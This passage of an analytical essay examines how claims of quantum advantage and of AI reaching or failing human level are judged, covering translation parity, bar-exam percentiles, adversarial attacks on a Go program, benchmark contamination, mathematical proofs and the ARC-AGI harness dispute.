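Classical computers have matched seven of the sixteen results, or 44%. They have matched one of the seven random circuit sampling results from Google, USTC and Quantinuum, and six of the other nine. Including the two intermediate cases would raise the overall share to 56%.

The share of claims that have been overturned depends just as much on what counts as a rebuttal. *A brief history* lists eleven claims of quantum advantage up to 2024. In two cases (18%), a classical computer had done the job faster than the quantum one. In four more, a known algorithm could probably do so on a classical computer of the near future, which brings the share to 55%. Including claims that had only faced a serious challenge raises it to 73%.

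Hagar's figure of eighteen months fits these claims only by the loosest standard. A fair test should include only claims at least eighteen months old, because recent claims that failed quickly are already counted as matched, while those that will fail later are not. Ten of the sixteen are old enough. Classical computers matched two of those ten within eighteen months and have now matched four in total. Google's 2023 experiment has stood for 43 months, and even the theorem that Hagar cites came 30 months after it. A similar theorem by Dorit Aharonov and colleagues dates from 2022, so if it counts as a rebuttal, it came before Google's claim.

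Hagar also mentions more than thirty announcements by American companies, or more than forty including Chinese efforts, but does not list them. The total would be a poor denominator for a failure rate anyway, because announcements about the same kind of experiment are not independent. A single program defeated the four photon experiments in *A brief history*, so those four failures reflect one idea. Likewise, the five larger sampling experiments that still stand all depend on nobody finding a much better classical algorithm for random circuits. If somebody did, several could be overturned at once.

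Counting claims also hides how much the experiments have improved. The sixteen claims fall into eight families. Classical computers have matched the first claim in six of them, but if we take the latest versions, including IBM's November revision, they have matched only three. In the sampling experiments, while classical programs were catching up with Google's 53-qubit circuit, experimenters moved on to larger circuits that nobody has yet simulated.

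## Claims that AI has reached human level on a task

When a claim of human-level performance is overturned, it is usually because someone measured the AI or the people badly. People improve far more slowly than the classical programs that overtook Google's Sycamore quantum chip in less than five years. If an AI system really translates as well as a professional this year, it will almost certainly do so next year too.

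People are also harder to measure than supercomputers, because they vary in skill and effort. Many benchmarks avoid this problem by having no human baseline. For *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks published at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 32.4% included a comparison with people, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. More of them, 78.2%, defined the ability being measured, but the reviewers judged 47.8% of those definitions to be contested, which leaves about 41% of the benchmarks with a widely agreed definition. When two reviewers coded the same paper, they agreed only moderately, so these percentages are rough.

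When a claim does not define the task, readers tend to infer a definition from the benchmark's name. In *AI now beats humans at basic tasks* (2024), Melanie Mitchell objects to the *Nature* headline that gave the piece its title. Beating people on a benchmark called "reading comprehension" is not the same as reading better than they do. Contamination and accidental cues can both inflate a score. One skin cancer classifier, for example, relied on the rulers in photographs of malignant tumours. Test scores may also predict real-world performance less well for machines than for people.

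### Translation, one sentence at a time

In March 2018 Microsoft researchers announced that their system had reached "human parity" in translating news from Chinese to English. In *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018), bilingual crowd workers rated from 0 to 100 how accurately an English sentence conveyed the meaning of a Chinese one. The machine's translations averaged 69.0, and translations the team had commissioned from an agency averaged 68.5.

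Hassan and colleagues defined parity as no statistically significant difference. By that definition, a small enough test will nearly always show parity. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 25 points, a gap must reach about 7 points to be significant with 100 ratings of each translator, but only 1.6 points with 1,827, the minimum they collected for each system. Their test was therefore large enough to detect a modest gap, if the raters could see one.

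The result also depended on which human translations the team chose. The translations supplied with the test set scored only 62.1, so the system would have looked clearly superhuman against them. Hassan and colleagues knew those translations contained errors and ordered better ones, which made the comparison harder for their system.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested the same machine and agency translations that August, but recruited professional translators and asked them which of two translations was better. Each of them judged both isolated sentences and whole news articles, which averaged about eight sentences. For accuracy, the preferences were:

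| Shown to raters | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single sentences | 49.5% | 9.1% | 41.4% |
| Whole articles | 37.0% | 11.0% | 52.0% |

The difference between machine and human translations was not statistically significant when raters judged single sentences, but it was when they judged whole articles. In one article, the human translator always called an app "WeChat Move the Car", while the machine translated the name as "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" in different places. A rater who sees only one sentence cannot notice this inconsistency. When other professionals judged only the quality of the English, without seeing the Chinese, they preferred the human translations even for single sentences.

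Two years later, Läubli, Castilho and colleagues (2020), in *A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation*, found more faults in the comparison. Half the Chinese test sentences had been translated from English. Translated text tends to be simpler, and on those sentences raters found no significant difference between machine and human translations. On sentences originally written in Chinese, they preferred the human translations. Judgments also differed by expertise, with two professional translators seeing a significant gap between human and machine while three language-technology researchers did not.

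Läubli and colleagues also counted errors in 150 sentences. The machine made at least one error in 118 of them, and the agency that Microsoft had used made one in 81. A second agency, which had edited its work heavily to make the English read well, made errors in 103, not significantly fewer than the machine. "Professional human translation" was therefore too vague a standard, because the machine was clearly worse than only one of the two agencies. These studies were small, with one to five raters per test, but a larger evaluation supported them. In 2018 a system for translating English into Czech beat the human translation at WMT, an annual conference that compares translation systems. In 2019 the organisers switched to original source texts and showed raters the surrounding document, and the same system did significantly worse than the human.

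Machine translations now usually beat human ones, even under the stricter rules. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) report that when professional annotators evaluated translations of texts originally written in the source language, the human translation was in the top group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. The change was quick. In *REBEAL*, Kim, Park and Kim (2026) report that human translations ranked first in five of the six WMT comparisons they examined from 2022 and 2023, but in none of the three from 2024.

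The newer evaluations may still miss the kind of error that overturned Microsoft's claim. Kim, Zouhar and colleagues (2026), in *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation*, asked professional translators to rate English–Korean translations using the method behind most of the 2025 results. Documents translated by a single system scored 86.1 on average, and documents that mixed passages from several systems scored 86.9. But when the researchers asked other raters which of the matched passages was the work of a single translator, the raters chose the single-system passage 87.3% of the time. Raters can notice inconsistency, but under this method they score one segment at a time and have nowhere to record it. The 2025 results are therefore good evidence about the accuracy of individual passages but weaker evidence about whole documents.

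Machines also still make mistakes that a competent person would not. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) contains 3,456 difficult examples across 109 languages. In one, three leading systems translated "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record" into Czech with a feminine word for "nurses". But contributors could submit an example only if at least eight of ten machine translations failed and a human one passed. People get a perfect score because of this rule, and Zouhar and colleagues say the benchmark isn't meant to estimate average quality.

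### Which people sat the exam

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, it said the model had scored in the top 10% on the Uniform Bar Exam, which law graduates in many American states take to qualify as lawyers. ABA Journal's *Latest version of ChatGPT aces bar exam with score nearing 90th percentile* gave the score as 297 out of 400, while OpenAI gave it as 298.

OpenAI did not explain how it calculated GPT-4's 90th-percentile result on the bar exam, and the exam's administrators do not publish percentiles. *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (Martínez, 2024) found that the figure roughly matches a chart for the February exam in Illinois. Most people who take the exam in February have already failed it in July. In Illinois in February 2021, 426 of the 710 candidates were repeating it. The median score in the February chart was about 264, compared with about 282 in July.

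Martínez kept GPT-4's score but compared it with different groups of test-takers. The comparison with July candidates used another Illinois chart. For first-time candidates, Martínez estimated the average and spread of scores from official data and assumed a bell-shaped distribution. For qualified lawyers, Martínez used only the part of that distribution above the pass mark.

| Comparison group | Whole exam | Multiple choice | Essays |
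| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| July candidates | 68th percentile | 86th | 48th |
| First-time candidates | 62nd | 79th | 42nd |
| Those who passed | 45th or 48th | 69th | 15th |

(For the whole exam among those who passed, Martínez gives 48th in the text and 45th in a table.)

The figure in the last row is lower because it excludes the candidates who failed, all of whom scored below GPT-4. Suppose 27 of every 100 first-time candidates fail. GPT-4 beat 62 of the 100, including all 27 who failed, so it beat 35 of the 73 who passed, or 48%.

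According to VnExpress' *Stellar or so-so?*, the researchers who first tested GPT-4 reject the recalculation. Part of the dispute is about what the percentile was for. No percentile is needed to judge whether GPT-4 could pass, because its score of 297 is well above even Arizona's high pass mark of 273. To compare GPT-4 with lawyers, the right group is the people who passed. Martínez also replicated the multiple-choice score but doubted the essay score because of how the original team had graded the essays.

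Even a correct percentile would not have shown that GPT-4 could do a lawyer's job. The exam covers general legal principles, and its multiple-choice questions are not much like legal practice. Much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4, so its exact percentile now matters little, but anyone who reports an AI's exam percentile still has to choose a comparison group.

### A superhuman player that amateurs can beat

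AI seemed to have surpassed the best human players at Go. In 2016 DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world, by four games to one, and later programs became much stronger. The freely available KataGo, for example, plays far above the level of any human professional in ordinary games.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, first released in November 2022, Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a second program solely to beat KataGo. It played repeatedly against a fixed copy of KataGo and learned which positions led to blunders. It eventually won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at superhuman settings, though it played poor Go by normal standards.

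In the most effective attack, the adversary lets KataGo build a chain of stones that loops around a small enemy group, then surrounds the loop from outside. KataGo treats the chain as safe until it is too late to save it, and loses a large part of the board. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and a co-author of the work, learned the attack and used it to win 14 of 15 games against KataGo without a computer's help during play.

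Ratings don't show this kind of weakness. A rating system puts every player on a single scale, so if KataGo is above the professionals and the professionals are above an amateur, KataGo should beat the amateur almost every time. This usually holds against opponents who play normally, but a rating built from normal games doesn't measure how a player does against someone who has studied that player's mistakes.

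KataGo still plays better than people in ordinary games, but the claim that no person can beat it was false even before anyone discovered the attack. Although human competitors usually improve very little, people became much better at beating KataGo in a few months because a program had shown them how.

KataGo's developers added examples of the attack to its training. In 2024 Tseng and colleagues tested that defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The defences worked against some known attacks, but newly trained adversaries beat all three, mostly with variations on the same loop attack. Anyone who needs a system to be reliable against a determined opponent therefore needs tests by people trying to make it fail, as well as average scores.

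### Remembered answers and faulty tests

Contamination is hard to measure from outside because developers seldom publish their training data. In *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, Reddy M and Karmakar (2026) tried three methods on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark covering 57 subjects, using six models that were already old at the time. They searched the web for 513 of its questions and flagged the 13.8% for which the results contained both the correct answer and a substantial part of the question's wording. They then had GPT-4o reword 100 other questions to describe people and things indirectly. Average accuracy fell from 61.5% to 54.5%, as it would if the models had partly remembered the original wording.

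That drop is weaker evidence than it looks, because GPT-4o wrote the new versions and was the only one of the six models whose score did not fall on them. The rewording may have made some questions harder or less clear for the other models. DeepSeek-R1, a capable model, got only 29.2% of the original questions right, barely better than guessing among four options. This more likely reflects a fault in the test than in the model. Reddy M and Karmakar also estimate that contamination raised accuracy by about 4 percentage points, but they did not measure this directly and instead multiplied the accuracy by the share of flagged questions and then by a fixed 0.4.

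The third method was to blank out a word in each question, or one of the wrong answers, and ask the models to restore it. This flagged 72.5% of questions, which is probably much too high an estimate of how many were memorised, because a fluent reader can often guess a missing word from the rest of the sentence. MMLU is probably contaminated, but this study doesn't show how much that raised the scores.

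The evidence was better for SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks that OpenAI released in 2024. Each task gives the model the code of a real open-source project and a description of a problem, and the model has to write a fix. The benchmark then runs hidden tests on the fix, based on those the project's programmers wrote to go with their own. The implied human score is therefore 100%, but those programmers could write the fix and the tests together, while the model has to work out from the description what the tests require.

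OpenAI stopped using the SWE-bench Verified benchmark in February 2026. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026), it did so because models had seen some of the problems in training and because many of the tests in OpenAI's audit rejected correct solutions. The audit covered 138 tasks that one of OpenAI's models had failed to solve consistently, and it found serious faults in 82 of them (59.4%). Some tests required a function name that the task description never mentioned, and others checked for features that the description had not asked for.

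Contamination inflated models' scores, while the faulty tests lowered them. If all 82 faulty tasks were impossible to solve from the description alone, and the other 418 were sound, a model could score at most 83.6% without luck or memory. The best models were then scoring about 80%. A rise to 90% would have looked like progress towards human level, but under those assumptions some of it would have had to come from luck or memory. The audit deliberately selected difficult tasks, so the 59.4% of audited tasks found faulty is not an estimate for the whole benchmark.

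Newer programming tests are meant to apply a more realistic standard. FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades a change on whether the project's maintainer would accept it. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reports a score of 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2, the highest among the models it compared. A model can do very well on an older test and still write code that maintainers would often reject.

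### Mathematics and proofs that a computer checks

Claims about AI in mathematics can also rest on a bad human baseline. The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind more than a thousand problems, and another mathematician, Thomas Bloom, keeps a website that lists a problem as "open" if Bloom does not know of a solution. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, an OpenAI vice-president, wrote on social media that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten previously unsolved Erdős problems. GPT-5 had found solutions that people had already published. Bloom called Weil's claim "a dramatic misrepresentation", and Weil deleted the post.

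The error was in the unstated claim that nobody had solved these problems before, not in the solutions themselves. Like the limit claims in quantum computing, it was a claim that something did not exist, based on one person not having come across it.

In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved a much better-known conjecture of Erdős's, from 1946, about how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Four points at the corners of a unit square give four such pairs, and pushing the square into a diamond made of two equilateral triangles gives five. Erdős conjectured that the maximum grows only slightly faster than n, and eventually stays below n^(1+δ) for any fixed δ above zero. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026), nine outside mathematicians verified the model's proof. Specialists had worked on the problem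 for decades, so there was little risk that a solution had already been published without their noticing.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. It states that every zero of the function, apart from those at the negative even integers, has a real part of 1/2. The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day, as they describe in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026).

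Nobody needs to read 17 million lines to trust the result. Lean has a small core program, the kernel, which accepts a step only if it follows from the axioms, the definitions and earlier steps by fixed rules, whether a person or an AI wrote it and however persuasive it sounds. A reader still has to check that the final statement is the Riemann hypothesis, that the definitions mean what they should, and that the proof adds no assumptions. The statement takes only a few lines, and Lean can list every axiom the proof uses. The kernel might contain a bug, but other people can run the proof through a separately written checker.

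Unlike in the cases above, the standard of success was fixed long before the attempt, so the claimant could not choose a favourable one. There are also no raters who might be careless or inexpert. Contamination cannot make a proof wrong, because a proof copied from the training data would still be a proof, although not a new one. The human baseline is simple, since nobody had proved the hypothesis in 167 years of trying. A proof also covers every case, including infinitely many zeros that no one will ever compute.

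Later progress cannot overturn a correct proof either. Five days after the first version of the proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis, a version more than 200 times shorter appeared, at 76,000 lines. In quantum computing, an improvement of that size by somebody else has often ended a claim, but here it confirmed the result. Michael Rubinstein's *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026) reports computer checks that confirmed both versions.

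Lean can check a proof, but people can still reasonably disagree about how much of this one to attribute to Claude. Alpöge guided the approach until, in his words, "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" (quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, November 2026). "AI is better than human mathematicians" is also a much broader claim than "this theorem is true", and would need the kind of comparison between AI and humans that went wrong in machine translation.

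The Erdős post embarrassed OpenAI and was a good reason to be more careful with announcements by its staff, but it provided little evidence about what AI would do next. GPT-5 had searched the literature and had not been tested on proving the ten problems unaided, so withdrawing the claim removed a false success without showing that the model had failed. Even a real failure would have been evidence about only one model in October 2025. The unit distance result came seven months later and the Riemann hypothesis result thirteen months later. A forecaster who had raised the odds of such results because of the post should have returned them to their earlier level, but had no reason to go lower.

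## Claims that a task is beyond AI

"AI cannot do this" is a limit claim, like "no ordinary computer can simulate this". Both generalize from methods that have failed to methods nobody has tried. A better method can overturn such a claim, as happened with Google's 10,000-year estimate. In AI, that method may be a better-trained model or a better way to use an existing one.

People make such claims at three strengths, often without saying which they mean.

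| Claim | Evidence it needs | What would refute it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current systems fail | Tests of the best systems available, with serious attempts to make them succeed | A system available at the time that succeeds |
| This kind of system will fail | A cause of failure that better training and software would leave in place | A later system of the same kind that succeeds |
| No machine can succeed | A proof | A mistake in the proof |

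Many disputes begin when someone treats failures by current systems as evidence about a whole kind of system. For example, the survey *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) takes low scores on interactive puzzles as a sign of "fundamental gaps in adaptive exploration capabilities". The scores alone cannot show that the gaps are fundamental, because a better-trained model might not have them.

For some narrow tasks, there are proofs that no machine can succeed. Suppose six actors and their six agents want to cross a river in a boat that holds three people, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) states that N pairs can cross in a boat that holds k people only if k is at least 4 or N is at most 2k − 1, so a boat for three can take at most five pairs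 across, whoever plans the trips. In June 2025 a team at Apple gave AI models the puzzle with six or more pairs and counted their failures as evidence of weak reasoning.

### Apple's puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out many intermediate steps before answering. They used four puzzles that could be enlarged one piece at a time, and a simulator checked every move. Two of the puzzles were river crossing and Tower of Hanoi. In Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, using a third peg as a spare. Only one disk may move at a time, and a larger disk may never go on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks and 255 for eight. The models had 25 attempts at each size, and most could write up to 64,000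 tokens (words or pieces of words) per attempt.

On every puzzle, accuracy fell to nearly zero beyond a certain size. The models began to fail at seven or eight disks in Tower of Hanoi, and mostly at three pairs in the river crossing, which takes only 11 moves. They also wrote fewer intermediate steps as they neared the point of failure, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that current approaches "may be encountering fundamental barriers to generalizable reasoning". This claim is hedged, but it covers a whole kind of system, and the evidence for it came from a handful of models.

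Compounding errors may explain part of the collapse. A model that gets each move right 99% of the time will complete the five-disk puzzle 73% of the time, the seven-disk puzzle 28%, the eight-disk puzzle 8% and the ten-disk puzzle about 0.003%. Its accuracy per move stays the same, but each extra disk roughly doubles the number of moves. A small, steady error rate doesn't explain why the models wrote less as the puzzles got harder, or why they failed at an 11-move river crossing.

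### What the replies changed

*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), a reply written mostly by the AI model Claude Opus, pointed out that the larger river crossings were impossible. It also objected that long solutions would not fit in the space allowed. At about ten tokens per move, the solution for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens and the one for 13 takes 82,000. When Lawsen instead asked several models for a program to print the 15-disk solution, they nearly always succeeded, although there were only a few trials.

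The objection that some of the puzzles were impossible was correct. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the cases with six or more pairs, which have no solution. The reason they gave was that "the puzzle dynamics shift considerably". They also dropped Tower of Hanoi above 12 disks.

The objection about space explains less. Lawsen concedes that most models collapsed before nine disks, well within the limit, and suggests that they stopped before they had to. One output read, "to avoid making this too long, I'll stop here". But Shojaee and colleagues report that with eight disks the first wrong move typically came at around move 40 of 255, and stopping early wouldn't cause a wrong move.

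The program is good evidence that the models knew the method. Shojaee and colleagues answer that allowing tools would be like letting a student use software in an exam on integration by hand. This defence is reasonable for a claim about carrying out a procedure unaided, but not for a claim about what an AI system can accomplish.

Dellibarda Varela and colleagues tested both objections on another model, Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked it for only a few moves at a time to remove the length problem, and it still failed consistently from about eight disks. On solvable river crossings, it succeeded with up to 100 pairs and a boat for four. These crossings are easy despite their size, because two pairs can row over and one pair can row back until everyone is across. Five pairs and a boat for three were much harder. Gemini also had little trouble with boats for two, while the models Apple tested failed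 with three pairs and a boat that size, so not all reasoning models of the time shared that failure.

A better method for Tower of Hanoi appeared in November 2025. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the 20-disk puzzle, which takes 1,048,575 moves, using gpt-4.1-mini, a small model without reasoning training. Each request gave the model the strategy, the current position and the previous move, and asked for one move. Their program threw away answers that were too long or badly formatted, and repeated the request until one move was three votes ahead of any other. If each answer is independently correct with probability p, and all the wrong answers agree (the worst case), the vote picks the correct move with probability

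p³ / (p³ + (1 − p)³)

The model's error rate was around one in 1,000. At that rate, the vote goes wrong about once in a billion moves, and the whole run has a 99.9% chance of being perfect. Without voting, the run would average about a thousand errors.

OpenAI had released gpt-4.1-mini two months before Apple's paper. A claim that no existing model could be used to solve such long puzzles would therefore have been false when Apple published, because only the surrounding program was missing. The same was true of several quantum claims. Meyerson and colleagues compare their result to quantum advantage, as a solution to a problem that a single agent cannot solve. This too is a claim about what AI cannot do, and it holds only if the single agent may not write code.

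A narrower version of Apple's finding still holds. In mid-2025, several leading models, working alone and without code, could not reliably carry out a long procedure even when they were given it. Later studies tested this with better designs. *Limits of Emergent Reasoning of Large Language Models in Agentic Frameworks* (2025) uses only Tower of Hanoi with up to eight disks, which avoids both impossible puzzles and output limits. *LEAD* (2026) gives models the best strategy and separates wrong moves from mistakes in recording the position.

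The drop in effort has also appeared in a later model. In *Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5 solved two of five easy instances of a puzzle called Galaxies, using 21,186 tokens on average. It solved none of the hard ones and used only 5,402. The drop doesn't occur on every puzzle. On Keen, GPT-5 also failed every hard instance but used more tokens than on the easier ones. GPT-5 was already an old model when these results came out, so they are weak evidence about the best models of late 2026.

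### ARC-AGI and its human baseline

ARC-AGI is a series of benchmarks, begun in 2019, whose puzzles are easy for people and hard for AI. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025) reports that OpenAI's o3 scored 3.0% on the second version in May 2025. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, cited that score as part of the evidence against very near-term artificial general intelligence. By November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results*.

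ARC-AGI-3, launched in March 2026, consists of 135 small games on a 64-by-64 grid. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting. Under the scoring rule in the ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a level earns (h/a)², where h is the human baseline number of actions and a is the number the AI takes, with a cap slightly above the human standard. An AI that needs twice as many actions as the baseline earns 25% for that level, and later levels count for more.

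The best model at launch, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Little of the gap comes from squaring the ratio, which lowers inefficient players' scores. The test stops an AI after about five times the human number of actions, so any level it completes earns at least (1/5)², or 4%. A total of 0.5% therefore means that the completed levels carried at most an eighth of the weight. The models mostly failed to finish levels, so the claim that current systems failed was sound.

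To set the human baseline, the foundation had ten members of the public try each game and kept the game only if at least two of them completed every level. The baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it, or the higher of the two middle values when the number of people is even. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* reports a total of 458 participants.

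The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games means that some people solved each one, not that a typical person would score 100%. Suppose four of ten people complete a level, in 20, 30, 40 and 60 actions. The baseline is 40 actions, and the six who failed don't affect it. Under the scoring rule, the ten people would average about 40% on that level.

The human baseline describes only successful players, as the forum user momom2 points out in *momom2's Shortform*. Leaving out the people who failed makes the AI look worse, as with GPT-4's bar exam score, so this baseline is a demanding one to beat. The same user calls the contrast between 100% for humans and under 1% for AI "basically p-hacking", meaning that the designers chose a measure that would give the result they wanted. That is too harsh, since the designers published the rules and the models did fail.

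### One model, two scores

Scores rose quickly after the spring, but how far they rose depends on the harness, the software that sets a model's tools, memory and number of attempts during a test. ARC Prize now uses two. The Standard harness carries forward only the notes a model writes down, not the hidden reasoning behind each move. The Provider Adapter harness keeps that reasoning between moves and condenses the conversation when it gets long.

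| Date (2026) | Model | Standard | Adapted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | – |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | – |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.7% |
| November | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |

(The standard scores for November come from two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz that month, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* and *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.)

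The argument over harnesses became public in August, when OpenAI said that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI had run the model through its own interface and retained its reasoning. The official test had discarded the model's reasoning after every action, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize replied that a fair comparison requires a standard setup without provider-specific settings.

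In September ARC Prize published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, which reports the model's scores with both harnesses. With the standard harness, it scored between 17.5% and 62.7%, depending on the reasoning effort the testers selected. With the adapter, it scored at least 96.7% at every setting, including "none". Its best run with the adapter also cost less, at about $19,000 compared with $26,000 with the standard harness. The model therefore seems to have lost most of its missing points on the standard test because it had trouble keeping track of what it had already worked out, rather than because it couldn't work out the games.

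The foundation defines beating ARC-AGI-3 as matching or exceeding human efficiency, averaged over all the private games. GPT-6 Astra did this in September on the adapted setup, for the 55 private games used to test commercial models. In the run at maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. Neither GPT-6.2 Astra nor Claude Fable 5.2 has done it on the standard setup. The setup also changes which of these two models is ahead, with Fable leading on the standard one and GPT-6.2 on the adapted one.

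The standard setup gives every model the same minimal interface so that differences in score come from the models and not from features their makers built. ARC Prize also thinks a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. It had good reason to be wary of harnesses. In early tests, one built at Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but left it at 0% on another. Its designers had seen a few of the public games and built in strategies that worked on only some games.

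However, the adapter preserves the model's own reasoning, much as a human player remembers the reason for the last move, and contains no strategies for the games. It is also closer to how customers can use the model. ARC Prize treats a third harness differently. There, GPT-6 Astra wrote and ran its own maze solvers and planning software, while the human players had no such tools, not even a scratch pad.

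I think the standard score is better for comparing models, but the adapted score is enough to refute the claim that AI cannot play these games as efficiently as people. That claim covers every reasonable way of running a model, so one fair success refutes it. The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, draws a misleading contrast, since the standard score of 62.7% came from a harness too. But anyone measuring progress should use the same harness throughout. OpenAI's best score on the standard setup rose from 7.8% in July to 62.7% in September, so comparing 7.8% with the adapted score of 99.9% exaggerates the improvement.

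### What a limit claim is good for

The launch claim for ARC-AGI-3 specified the models, the setup, the scoring rule and the date. It is still true of March 2026, and later progress can be measured against it. ARC Prize had also expected AI to need substantially more actions than people even when it solved a game. GPT-6 Astra used about half as many actions per level as people did, and ARC Prize acknowledged that its expectation had been wrong. It would be much harder to tell when a "fundamental gap" had closed.

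A claim that one kind of system cannot do a task can also remain true if it defines that kind narrowly. The foundation had long argued that language models without a reasoning stage could not handle ARC-AGI-1, however much training data they received. It reported in 2026 that the latest such models still did poorly. Reasoning models could handle the benchmark, so the claim helped to identify what the other models lacked, although the broader claim that AI cannot do ARC-AGI-1 would have been wrong.

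A model can also pass a test and still have some of the weaknesses the test was meant to detect. The foundation believes that models had trained on large amounts of ARC-like material by the time they did well on the first two versions. As evidence, it cites a Gemini model that used ARC's numerical colour code without being told it. Keeping the ARC-AGI-3 games private prevents a model from memorising them, but not from training on similar ones. There is no direct evidence that such training explains GPT-6's scores. Still, the games have fixed rules and definite goals, and success at them may not carry over to messier problems.

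Other puzzles are still hard for AI models. *Puzzling-Bench* (2026) tested models on 255 puzzles written by people. GPT-6.1 Sol, which scored 96.4% on ARC-AGI-3, had the best result of any model tested, at 74.8% with hints provided. Many current models still fail ARC-AGI-3. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November 2026, scored 96.5% on the first version of ARC-AGI, 81.7% on the second and 2.6% on the third.

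## Changed standards and the declaration of general intelligence

ARC Prize released the second version of ARC-AGI a few months after OpenAI's o3 did well on the first, and the third as models approached human scores on the second. To someone who thinks AI is already intelligent, this can look like moving the goalposts.

Moving the goalposts means changing the standard after a result to avoid a conclusion that one had agreed the result would support. People often make this accusation when they can show only that a standard has changed, which also happens for other reasons.

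Sometimes a standard changes because the old test was bad. The researchers who asked raters to judge whole articles instead of single sentences made the test harder for Microsoft's translation system, but they could point to errors the old test missed, such as an app whose name kept changing within an article. Sometimes a critic accepts the result and asks a new question, such as whether a system that translates news can also translate novels. And sometimes the public hears from a different expert. If one expert thought in 1990 that chess required general intelligence and another never did, reporters will interview the second after a computer wins. Readers then think "the experts" have raised their standard, although neither expert has changed their mind.

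Four questions help to tell these cases apart:

- Did the critic state the new standard before the result?
- Does the critic concede that the system met the old one?
- Would the critic's complaint about the old test still be a good one if the system had failed it?
- Could any result satisfy the new standard?

An honest critic can fail the first of these, because a surprising result often exposes the fault in a test. The last matters most for forecasting, because a standard that no result could meet can't help predict anything.

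*Summits and Goalposts*, a 2026 essay, proposes another criterion, borrowed from the philosopher of science Imre Lakatos, under which a critic may revise a standard if the revision leads to new tests and predictions. When Uranus strayed from its predicted orbit, astronomers suggested that an unseen planet was pulling on it, calculated where the planet should be, and found Neptune there. Defenders of an Earth-centred universe also adjusted their theory to fit awkward observations, but their adjustments predicted nothing new. The criterion is a good way to judge a line of research over several years. It doesn't settle whether a particular critic owes a concession, since a critic can propose an excellent new test and still refuse to admit having lost on the old one.

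### The AI effect

People tend to stop counting an ability as intelligence once a machine has it, a habit known as the AI effect. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* (November 2025) attributes a version of the idea to the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who argued that we redefine "real intelligence" to keep people distinct from machines. Chess lost much of its standing as a sign of thought after IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, and Go followed two decades later.

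Critics do change their standards after a machine succeeds, but the chess case is weak evidence of bad faith. Deep Blue could only play chess, so anyone who had expected a chess champion to be generally intelligent learned that playing chess well doesn't require general intelligence. The critic's complaint that the program was narrow also meets the third test, because it would have applied equally if the program had played badly. The accusation of bad faith is fairer against someone who says for years that a task requires understanding, then calls it mere statistics when a machine succeeds, without explaining what was wrong with the earlier reasoning.

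### Both sides of the quantum dispute changed the standard

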